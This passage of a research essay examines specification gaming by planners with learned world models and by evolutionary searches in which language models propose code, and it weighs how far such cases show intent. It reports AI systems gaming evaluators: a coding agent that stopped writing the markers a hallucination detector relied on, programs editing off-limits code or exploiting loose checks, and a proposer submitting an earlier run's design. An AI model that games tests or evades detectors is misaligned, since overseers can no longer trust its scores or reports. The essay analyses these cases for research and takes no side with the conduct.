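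The cross-entropy method is a common way to search. The planner draws random action sequences from a bell curve, scores each one in the model and keeps the best ones. It then fits a new bell curve to those and repeats. This is very close to an evolutionary algorithm, except that the candidates are plans and the process runs inside the controller before each action.

A learned model is accurate only for situations like those in its training data, and a search can easily reach situations unlike them. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) tested this in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, using a simulated two-joint arm that had to push a cylinder to a target. They trained several kinds of model on 5,000 recordings of the arm making smooth random movements. They then searched for the best sequence of forces under each model and ran each sequence in the simulator.

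All the models predicted similar rewards for their best plans, but the simpler models' plans did much worse than predicted. Some of those plans relied on the cylinder moving without anything touching it, or on the arm passing through it. The forces in such plans changed sharply from moment to moment, unlike anything in the recordings.

The master list cites this paper for its entry on planners that go through the "worst-modeled parts" of the environment. That isn't quite accurate, because a planner favours only the errors that make a plan look better than it is. The experiment also did not use model-predictive control, though the entry might suggest it did. The arm carried out its whole plan without observing the scene again, so it could not correct a mistake. Replanning would have helped with some errors, but a planner whose model wrongly predicts that a push will work may try the same push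 again.

These plans fit the definition of specification gaming poorly. The cylinder did not reach its target, so the arm failed both the literal objective and the intended one, and only the predicted outcome scored well. The case can still count if one treats the learned model as part of the specification, much as Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) connects the two kinds of failure by adapting Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward to learned models. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the true environment. The paper proves that for any such pair of policies, some faulty reward function also reverses their ranking. However, a faulty model cannot produce every reversal that a faulty reward can. If the reward depends only on which of two buttons a robot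 presses, a wrong reward can favour the wrong button, but a wrong model of what happens next cannot change the ranking.

The same paper finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough. Even restricting the planner to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety. For reward functions, by contrast, a finite list of policies allows some safe and useful proxy, except in a few special cases. Both results use an equally strict standard of safety. Under a looser standard that tolerates small reversals, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to be safe.

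A longer horizon gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In a rough calculation where the model makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time, a prediction of H steps is free of serious mistakes with probability 0.99^H, which is 95% for 5 steps, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. A planner does worse than this because it searches for plans that the model's mistakes make look better than they are. But a short horizon can also cause failures, even with a perfect emulator. In *Pac-Man*, PlayFun died with 13 dots left because it had wandered so far from them that none of the futures it simulated reached any.

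### The cartwheeling half-cheetah

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) controlled it with PETS, an algorithm that learns a set of neural-network models and plans with them using model-predictive control and the cross-entropy method. They wanted to see how much better PETS would do if another program adjusted its settings, such as the learning rate and the planning horizon.

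Some of the settings that the tuning found made the half-cheetah do one cartwheel after another instead of running. Ordinary running earned about 10,000 points per trial, while the best tuned agents averaged around 50,000. Some of them went so fast that numbers in the MuJoCo simulator overflowed and the run broke down.

The agent exploited a reward that counted speed but ignored the manner of moving, and a simulator that could not handle the resulting motion. It was not exploiting an error in its own learned models, though it may look that way. A plan that exploits such an error does well in prediction but badly when the controller carries it out. The cartwheels earned high rewards in MuJoCo, which served as the real environment in this experiment, so the learned models must have been good enough to plan real cartwheels.

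The planner also needed the right experience. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent could learn to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. One of the tuning methods, an evolutionary one, regularly replaced the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth and slightly changed the copies' settings. A variant also sent agents back to an earlier state whenever their performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the search settings, it produced good runners but no cartwheels, apparently because it removed fallen agents before they could learn to roll.

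The half-cheetah belongs to both families on the lists. A planner predicted speed and chose the movements, while an outside program compared whole agents and copied the successful ones. The planner probably did not predict the overflow, which in one logged run came after 40 simulated seconds, far beyond the few dozen steps such planners usually look ahead.

### How much of the problem remains

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists model exploitation among the problems of planning and calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". "Adversarial" is figurative here, because an adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme requires an agent with different goals, whereas a planner that acts on its model's errors does badly on its own objective. It fails because of the optimizer's curse and because it searches outside the range where its model works.

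Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured how this develops during a single search. Their test was a maze in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a place shown in a picture. An existing planner improved its action sequences by gradient steps that reduced the predicted distance to the target. For a plan a, they write

predicted cost(a) = true cost(a) − optimism(a)

A step can therefore lower the predicted cost by making the plan better or by making the model more wrong about it. To separate these effects, the researchers saved 720 situations and ran the plans in the simulator from each one. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and true error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

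They also checked whether the model could tell good plans from bad ones. In each of 300 situations, they gave it eight plans from each of three sources. Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and true errors | Model picked the best plan | True error of the plan it picked | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
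| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A second network that suggests plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could rank plans that resembled its training data, but did no better than chance on plans that a long search had optimised against it. This may be partly because eight optimised plans differ less in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Even so, when Liu and colleagues skipped the search and had the model pick one of 100 plans suggested by the second network, the true error was 20.2, lower than after any number of search steps they tested.

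Remedies of this kind keep the search close to familiar actions. In 2017, Mishra and colleagues trained a second network to produce movements like those in their recordings and let the planner search only among these. Its plans then did about as well as predicted. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that draws its candidates from actions near the one a trained robot controller would have chosen, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. However, a planner confined to familiar actions may miss a good unfamiliar one.

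Another approach is to repair the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) ran the planner's action sequences in the true simulator and trained the model further on the results. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used a similar method on a simulated arm that picks up cubes. One of its models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search could not fix this, so the researchers collected the planner's failures, trained the model on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers did not establish when the problem would recur.

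A planner with a learned model can work without noticeable exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a jointed pendulum has to swing itself upright, and found only small differences over 30 test runs. The paper suggests that this was likely because the planner used a short horizon and replanned at every step. The comparison covered only one task, so it is limited evidence.

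### A Doom player that did not plan

*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a case that resembles that of the arm that moved a cylinder without touching it. They trained a neural network to imitate a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs, then evolved a controller inside the imitation, scoring it by how long it survived. Some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game.

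In both cases, a learned model was wrong about the consequences of unusual actions. But the Doom controller did not search through possible futures, although it had access to a model of the world. It was a single layer of weights that turned the current picture and the internal state of the imitation game into a move. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES tested many sets of weights in the imitation game and used the ones that survived longest to generate the next sets.

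CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method are similar. Both draw candidates from a bell curve and shift the curve towards the best ones. PETS searches for action sequences and repeats the search before every move, whereas the search in the Doom case was for sets of controller weights and ended before the finished controller played.

If someone corrected a PETS planner's model, the planner would use the corrected model to compute its next plan. The frozen Doom controller would still respond to the same inputs with the same moves, because it has no step that checks whether those moves still score well. The master list calls both the Doom player and planners that exploit a learned model "agents". A reader who knew only that each had exploited a world model could not tell which of them computed a score as it acted.

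### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is harder to classify. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find new ideas, and it could also modify those heuristics. Each heuristic had a number called its worth, which helped determine what the program did next. In the best-known story about Eurisko, one heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and recorded itself as their discoverer, which raised its own worth.

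The master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, offers little support for this story. Its entry cites only a 1984 article by the journalist George Johnson, and credits two earlier collectors, Catherine Olsson and Stuart Armstrong, with passing the story on. It does not cite a paper by Lenat, who was in the best position to know what had happened. The entry also says that a "game-playing agent" inserted its own name, but in the story it was one of the program's many rules that did this. The list's other Eurisko entry gives Lenat as the author but links to the same article.

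If the story is true, selection could explain it without the heuristic wanting credit. Eurisko generated new heuristics and raised the worth of those credited with discoveries, so a heuristic that happened to add its name to others' discoveries would have gained worth too. Selection would have favoured this trick because it benefited only the heuristic that used it, whereas deleting the answer files had helped all the evolved programs equally. Sims's creatures could not have done anything similar, because they could not access the record of their scores.

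The other entry is about Eurisko, which won the Trillion Credit Squadron war-game tournament two years in a row. One of its tricks was to spend the budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. Lenat presumably wanted it to win, and it did so within the rules. The loophole was in the tournament's rules, not in the objective Lenat gave it.

### What a planner pursues

PlayFun and PETS pursue an objective in a definite sense. Each runs a search, written by a person, that ranks predicted futures with a function that a person wrote or fitted to data. Replacing this function can change the next move without any retraining. Mishra and colleagues cite this as an advantage of learned models, since the same model can serve many tasks. These cases are good evidence that a search during play will find errors in an objective or a model. They do not show that training produces such a search,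 because nobody trained PlayFun or PETS to search. Whether a trained network could come to contain one is a separate question.

One could even say that a planner is a reward-seeker in the full sense. It chooses actions because they lead to a higher predicted score, even when they depart from the task, as PlayFun's did in Tetris. On this view, PlayFun was already a reward-seeker in 2013, even though a person wrote its search.

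But a planner can use a scoring function without having high scores as its goal. Suppose a robot's planner ranks futures with a function r, and one available plan would rewrite r to return a million for everything. The planner evaluates this plan with the current r, not the rewritten one. If the current r scores the resulting situation 2 and a tidy kitchen 3, the robot tidies the kitchen.

A planner with a different design might choose differently. Some planners learn to predict the reward itself as a number that arrives from outside, as the model in *Dream-MPC* does. If such a planner had data on what happens after someone tampers with the reward, it could predict the million and choose the plan that leads to it. That would be much closer to seeking reward for its own sake. In the pendulum task, the planner had no way to tamper with anything.

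PlayFun was of the first type. It also followed its own copy of the score, not the one a person would use to judge its play. If a new version of Tetris deducted points for badly placed pieces, PlayFun would still use the objective it had derived from the old recording. Its scoring code ran outside the emulator, where button presses couldn't change it, so pausing Tetris is no evidence that PlayFun would have tampered with that code if it could.

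## Evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes

The evolutionary algorithms described so far change their candidates at random. In newer systems, a language model writes the changes. The model can read the program it is altering and, in some systems, the tests and scoring code. Unlike a random process, it could therefore in principle write an exploit because it predicts that the exploit will score well.

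### How the search works

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which they tried on 67 mathematical problems. It runs the usual evolutionary loop on programs, scoring them and breeding from the best. A language model receives some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions. The user also supplies the evaluator, the code that runs and scores each new program.

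In the most frequently used mode, each program runs its own search. It might have 100 seconds to find the best graph or arrangement of points, and it is scored on what it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute, and those trials may produce an exploit that the language model did not predict.

In the standard form of the method, the language model's weights stay fixed during the search, so it is wrong to say that "the model learned to cheat" when an exploit turns up halfway through. The archive of programs changes, and the prompt changes with it. A model whose prompt contains high-scoring exploits will tend to write more of them, just as it would continue any other pattern. However, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) mentions work that also trains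 the proposing model by reinforcement learning, and there "learned" could be accurate.

### Loopholes in scoring code

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, became known for its work on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Its language model wrote functions that ranked the points, and other code used the ranking to build a set. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues about several exploits the team had seen. Some programs changed their own input arguments or global variables. Some returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical vectors that hit an edge case. Others called library functions whose names the model had guessed. In one case, a program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

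Random edits could plausibly produce a wrong type or a list of identical vectors. They would almost never produce a working call to an unfamiliar library, since even a ten-letter name is one of about 10¹⁴ possible strings. The altered answer resembles the deleted answer files in GenProg, but a single random change was enough to delete those files, while finding and rewriting one item in memory takes several coordinated steps. The proposer's knowledge of code therefore probably mattered here, though this doesn't imply that the model was scheming. Novikov calls the models of the time very simple and credits FunSearch's success on cap sets to hill climbing. His account lists examples but doesn't report how often the exploits occurred or how they were fixed.

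Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve too, and trace some of it to evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points. Suppose that a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at every one of those points and is negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models that formed part of the set-up.

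Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, gives another example in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices, but the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Eight vertices could pass such a check by forming two clusters of four, each narrower than the verifier's tolerance. The distances from any point to the members of a cluster differ by at most the cluster's width, so the verifier would treat each vertex as equidistant from the four in the other cluster. Exact arithmetic would close this loophole.

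*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a loophole in the information that candidates received. A ranking function assigns each stage of a procedure a value that keeps falling, to prove that the procedure must end. In the first few AlphaEvolve runs, some candidates used the number of geometric objects that the procedure had created so far. This number rises at every stage, so its negative falls at every stage, even if the procedure never ends.

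*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacks as a frequent failure. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." To prevent this, a second language-model agent checked each experiment against a list of known loopholes before evolution began. The study found the agent effective at spotting common loopholes.

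### Evaluators that are themselves models

ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, generates programming puzzles and sorts them by which of ten skills they require. It tries to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills, of which there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each skill is either needed or not. One language model receives a target set of skills and writes a puzzle with a solution. A second model reads the code and labels the skills the puzzle requires, and ACES files the puzzle under those labels.

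Dharna and colleagues report that, in a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began its code with a comment listing impressive skills, such as tree traversal, but the simple script below used none of them. The labeller repeated the listed skills. Mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive, which made the system appear to be producing great variety. Pourcel's team fixed this by showing the labeller only the bare solution.

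Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying to find a shortcut, but it may simply have been repeating its prompt. The prompt had asked for particular skills, and language models often restate a request in a comment at the top of their code. Whatever the reason for the comment, a puzzle that had one then went into an empty part of the archive and stayed there. The generator's behaviour in that one test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

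Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, had a similar problem. It scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. The search produced prompts so strange that the classifier labeled safe responses unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the archive. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared responses and was harder to fool.

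### One missing piece of code

The best-documented exploits of this kind come from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the key-value cache. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding most of these results. Poudel and colleagues evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, and scored each policy by how well a language model answered questions using only the results that the policy kept.

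Two of four 500-round runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens, compared with 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Both policies had actually discarded nothing. A correct policy sorts the tokens so that the k best come last, then returns the last k. The language model had left out the code that cuts the list, so the program returned every token, and the evaluator didn't check how many came back. With the missing code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best policy the project found. The repaired evaluator rejects any output of the wrong length.

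The same omission appeared in a longer run. At round 1,073 the best program was a legitimate one that scored 90.5 on a small first test and 90.7 on a larger second one. At round 1,264 a program scored 96.1 and 95.6. The archive ranked programs by

0.25 · (first score) + 0.75 · (second score)

so the new program beat the old one by 95.7 to 90.7, and the search dropped the legitimate policy. This time the language model had rewritten a function that the researchers meant to be off-limits. Comments in the file marked which part it could edit, but OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers and its software didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the markers and adding a sentence about them to the prompt. They also recommend proposers that reason before they answer, which they expect to respect such limits more often.

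Forgetting to cut the list is an ordinary programming mistake, and it can explain all of this without any cunning. If one edit in 500 contained the mistake, the probability of at least one such edit would be about 63% in 500 rounds and 95% in 1,500. Selection would then keep the mistake because it raised the score.

### Removing the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model use tools to edit software. The agents modify their own code, but their language model stays fixed. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment meant to stop the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up tool calls and their results, which it sometimes did when its input was very long.

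To detect this, the researchers had the agent add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's score was its average over three programming tasks, with a maximum of 2. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting imaginary tool results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, so the model had none to imitate and the detector found nothing, although the problem remained.

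This looks worse than the missing slice, because changing the markers was against the instructions. But the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and the modified program describes the change as a formatting improvement ("Use structured format instead of text markers"). Better logging was also an early step towards the legitimate agent. The proposer may have guessed what the markers were for, or it may have reorganised the log carelessly and got lucky.

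### Barring exploits from parenthood

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a system in which coding agents propose the candidates. These agents can read files, run programs and fix errors before they submit a candidate. After the evaluator scores the candidate, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates that fail this check can't become parents.

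The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Each condition had a budget of 40 million tokens and two runs. Some agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

| Proposing model | Database | Average candidates per run, with the check | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
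|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the check, the more capable model's highest recorded score was over ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues dealt with such results by removing every score above 3. That is a safe limit, because the circles' total area π·Σr² can't exceed 1, and so

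Σr ≤ √(26 · Σr²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

They write that the check improved results with the more capable model, but their table shows a tie in one setting and a small loss in the other. The check used part of the budget, and runs with it produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The exploits also did less damage than one might expect in runs without the check. Vesper drew 30% of parents from the bottom 80% of scores, which may have been enough to keep programs without exploits in the search.

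*DarwinX* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into the score. It evolves the software around a language-model agent and counts a candidate's successes only if they pass when the system verifies them again. Under this rule, invalid attempts fell from 293 to 17 and the exploits disappeared, so selection can also remove exploits if the score penalises them.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

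In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared evolutionary search with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They wrote 72 simulated sets of rules, each with known loopholes. In 32, the loopholes came from real regulations that authorities later amended. Another 20 had invented loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented loopholes into fictional worlds. A language model, which was not prompted to find loopholes, proposed strategies in plain words for scoring well under the rules, and a second model simulated and scored the results.

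Each method could try 60 strategies per set of rules. Reinforcement learning updated the weights of the model proposing strategies after each of ten rounds. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept the weights fixed and had a language model combine and alter earlier strategies. A third method drew all its strategies from the unchanged model at once. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

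| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| One-off sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |

Liu, Mou and colleagues conclude that changing the weights finds loopholes that other searches miss. This holds for the real regulations, where 91% of reinforcement learning's strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% of EvoPrompt's. A language-model judge also rated EvoPrompt's strategies there as less feasible (1.9 out of 4, against 2.8 for reinforcement learning). But the two methods tied on the invented loopholes, and reinforcement learning came last on the fictional ones. The methods were matched on the number of strategies but not on computation, since reinforcement learning also used computation to update the weights.

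Reinforcement learning had the advantage of storing what the model learned in its weights, so the model could use it on new tasks. A model trained only on the real regulations found more of the invented and fictional loopholes than models trained directly on those tasks, by more than 15 percentage points at its best. EvoPrompt leaves the proposer's weights frozen, so its gains stay in its collection of strategies.

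Evolution can also change a language model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of them, and report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. Like the program that evolved the Q\*bert players, this method scores noisy copies of one network. In its usual form, it then moves the weights θ by

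Δθ = (α / Nσ) · Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

where N is the number of copies, σεᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's score, and α sets the size of the step. On average, this raises the mean score of all the weight settings near θ, not just the score at θ itself.

That suggests why some exploits might be harder to reach. For example, an exploit might score 10 but survive only a tenth of the random changes, and score nothing otherwise. The average score in its neighbourhood would be 1. A legitimate solution that scores 5 and survives every change would average 5, so the method would select it instead. An exploit that survives most changes would not be penalised in this way, and the Q\*bert players show that evolution strategies can find exploits. The result of Qiu and colleagues is therefore a reason to doubt that reward hacking is equally likely under every training method, but not a reason to expect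 evolution to prevent it.

### Telling selection from intent

Three quantities help to separate what the proposer contributes from what selection contributes. Let p be the probability that a change to a clean program introduces an exploit, q the probability that the offspring of an exploit is still one, and x the share of parents that are exploits. Then

share of exploits among new candidates = (1 − x) · p + x · q

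Selection raises x, whereas a proposer that aims at loopholes would have a high p. With p = 0.002 and q = 0.9, the share of exploits starts at 0.2% and reaches 90% once every parent is an exploit. An archive full of exploits is therefore very weak evidence about p.

Researchers could measure p most directly by having the language model write several hundred changes to a clean program and reading them before scoring any. None of these projects reports doing this. Poudel and colleagues read the code only after they noticed suspicious scores, and Vesper's check runs after the evaluator. Vesper's agents record what they tried and why, so the material for such a study may already exist.

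A second approach is to compare the rate of exploits with and without selection. Vesper comes close to this because its check keeps x near zero. Its rates of 7.8% and 16.6% are therefore rough estimates of p for GPT-5.2-Codex, and they are far too high to be explained by rare slips that selection preserved. One weakness is that the agents can run the evaluator while they work, which allows some trial and error before they submit anything. Another is that the weaker model did all the checking, including the checking of its own programs. The weaker model's rate of zero is still believable, since its unchecked runs never recorded an impossible score.

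The loophole experiment made a similar comparison between EvoPrompt and one-off sampling, which does not breed new strategies from earlier ones. One-off sampling found about as many loopholes as EvoPrompt in two of the three groups. EvoPrompt did clearly better only on the invented loopholes, by 8 percentage points. The unchanged model could already find most of the loopholes that EvoPrompt found.

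Researchers can also vary what the proposer knows about the evaluator. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the functions that checked for imaginary tool calls, though it gives no figures. The circle-packing runs offer a less controlled comparison. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex inside OpenEvolve, where it answered single prompts and could not explore the files. It wrote about 1,500 programs per run, and the highest recorded score was 2.54, which a valid packing can reach. In Vesper, where it could read and run the evaluation code, the same model produced impossible scores above ten billion. The two systems differ in many other ways, so access to the evaluator is only the most likely cause of the difference.

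*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes one run in which the proposer came across the winning design from an earlier run and submitted it as its own. When the researchers hid the archived files and repeated the run from the same random seed, the result was 2.6 times worse. They then gave each run a separate home directory, because the proposer's software also saved old conversations.

These comparisons suggest that some proposers use information about the evaluator, which random mutation cannot do. They don't show whether a proposer would pursue a high score without being asked. The prompt usually asks for one, so an exploit may be a literal attempt to follow instructions. In a sharper experiment, the prompt would describe a flaw that the evaluator does not have. Programs written to exploit that flaw would score no higher, so selection could not explain them if they kept appearing. The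 experiment could then be repeated with a prompt that asks only for a good solution and never mentions a score, to show how much of the effect came from the request for a high score.

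## Describing evolution and its products as if they had aims

Writers describe Sims's creatures and GenProg's patched programs as cheats that learn, discover and outwit, in much the same words they use for language models that propose changes. Such a model can at least read a prompt to get a high score, whereas the creatures and programs had no prompt to read.

One example is the walker that clipped one leg into the other in *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTuber Code Bullet. The walker, a figure made of blocks, folds its legs underneath it and slides across the screen on its side. Krakovna and colleagues write that the robot "figured out" how to do this. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the sliding to "phantom forces" in Box2D, a 2D game physics engine. Physics engines usually push overlapping objects apart, and such a push probably moved the walker.

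The master list and a fuller copy of it, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, both list the walker under evolved creatures, but neither names the algorithm. The label is probably right, because Code Bullet has also written an implementation of NEAT, a method that evolves a neural network's connections along with their strengths. In standard NEAT, each network stays fixed during its trial. If Code Bullet used it here, the robot in the clip inherited most of its way of moving from high-scoring ancestors, and neither it nor any other robot figured anything out during its trial.

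The fuller copy also gives most entries an "intended goal" and a "misspecified goal". For the walker, the intended goal is walking speed and the misspecified goal is velocity in a physics simulator. The misspecified goal is only the scoring rule, though it is easy to read as something the walker wanted. That reading makes little sense in the entry on Ofria's organisms, where the "misspecified goal" is the rule for deleting fast mutants.

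Press retellings go further. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) compares such systems to a devious child who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep. It also recasts Ellefsen's foraging networks as a mushroom identifier that proved unreliable in the real world, although those networks were only given simulated food. A blog post, *How AI Agents Cheat*, introduces its examples as agents that cheat to accomplish tasks or get higher scores, but one example, the cannibals of PolyWorld, had no written task and no score.

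### The creature as agent and the process as agent

Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that people speak of mother nature choosing the best traits and of animals having interests and strategies. Okasha distinguishes these two habits. According to Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), type 1 thinking treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from hungry animals. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as an agent, as when a biologist says that nature gave the cactus its spines.

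Writers sometimes use the same verb for evolution and for its products. In the 2005 video game NERO, players train robot soldiers that evolve while the game runs, and can put up walls to teach them to go round obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the game engine. Lehman and colleagues write that "evolution figured out" this trick, whereas Krakovna and colleagues write that the walking robot itself figured out its trick. Lehman and colleagues then treat the robots as agents too, writing that they "acquiesced" in walking round the walls after the NERO team fixed the bug.

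Lehman and colleagues know that describing evolution as if it had aims is a figure of speech. They deny that evolution has foresight, and they put "outsmarting" and "playing dead" in quotation marks. But they don't use quotation marks when they write that evolution "discovered another cheat" in Krčah's jumping experiment, or that Sims's swimmers "learned" to exploit a bug.

With reinforcement learning, the two habits are harder to tell apart, and mixing them does less harm. The same controller goes through all of the training, so "it learned" is a fair summary. That summary would not fit Sims's last swimmer, which had existed for only one trial.

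Okasha thinks that type 1 thinking is often justified and that type 2 thinking often goes too far. His defence of type 1 rests on three kinds of biological fact, none of which requires an organism such as a cactus to have thoughts: its behaviour may be directed at a goal, it may respond flexibly to its surroundings, and its traits may be adaptations, meaning that they give an advantage and evolved for that reason. Only the third applies to Sims's falling creature and, in Okasha's account, to genes, which he is more cautious about calling agents than he is with organisms.

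He also requires unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they serve a single overall goal. Some flowering plants fall short of this because they carry mitochondrial genes that stop them from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so the loss of pollen doesn't reduce the spread of those genes, but it does reduce the spread of the plant's other genes. Sims's creatures meet the condition better, since a single score determined which whole genomes the program copied. But nothing suggests that they kept track of their speed, so unity of purpose can't be enough to show that a creature pursues anything.

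Okasha's doubts about type 2 thinking apply less well to evolutionary algorithms than to nature. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. But Sims's program ranked creatures by a score, so it is close to literally true that the program was searching for fast creatures. The program would also meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. "Discovered another cheat" goes too far, because a cheat knows what the rules are meant to achieve, and Krčah's program contained only a rule about the height of a block, not his aim of producing jumping.

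### Reasons that nobody had

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "free-floating rationales" to talk about the reasons for a design without claiming that anyone had them in mind. A cactus has spines for a reason, although neither a cactus nor a designer ever thought of it. In passages quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett says that such reasons are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them. As Rouse summarises the view in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

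Krčah's somersaulting creatures fit this description well. They had a top-heavy shape for a reason, which was that it swung the measured foot into the air. The creatures did not know this, and Krčah learned it only by watching them. The organisms that stopped replicating when tested did so for the same kind of reason, since Ofria's filter deleted the fast mutants that kept replicating.

The deletion of the answer files probably had no free-floating rationale, although it looks more like deliberate sabotage than either of these and *Specification Gaming Examples* says that GenProg "learns to delete" them. A trait has such a rationale only if it spread because of what it did for those that had it, which is what Sober means by selection *for* a trait. The deletion helped every program equally, so it gave the program that did it no advantage over the others.

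Simple exploits call for extra caution here. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* points out that an unworked stone may happen to make a serviceable hand axe, but nobody would expect lightning to produce a pocket watch or a jellyfish by striking heaps of matter. A more sophisticated structure gives better grounds for thinking that something shaped it for a purpose. A deletion that takes one random edit is more like the stone, so it gives weaker grounds for that conclusion.

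New Savanna argues that free-floating rationales are redundant, because adding a reason to a description of the pattern of what survived makes nothing more predictable. This seems right about prediction, since anyone who knows that Krčah's program measured the foot can work out what would happen under another rule without using the word "reason". But New Savanna later distinguished prediction from explanation, and a rationale can still be a convenient short explanation of why a shape is common.

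Dennett also made the bolder claim that human minds get their aims from natural selection, much as a computer program gets its aims from its programmer. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position*, argues that this misunderstands how natural selection works. The explanation of Krčah's creatures doesn't depend on who is right, because it attributes no aims to them.

### When a description in terms of goals is justified

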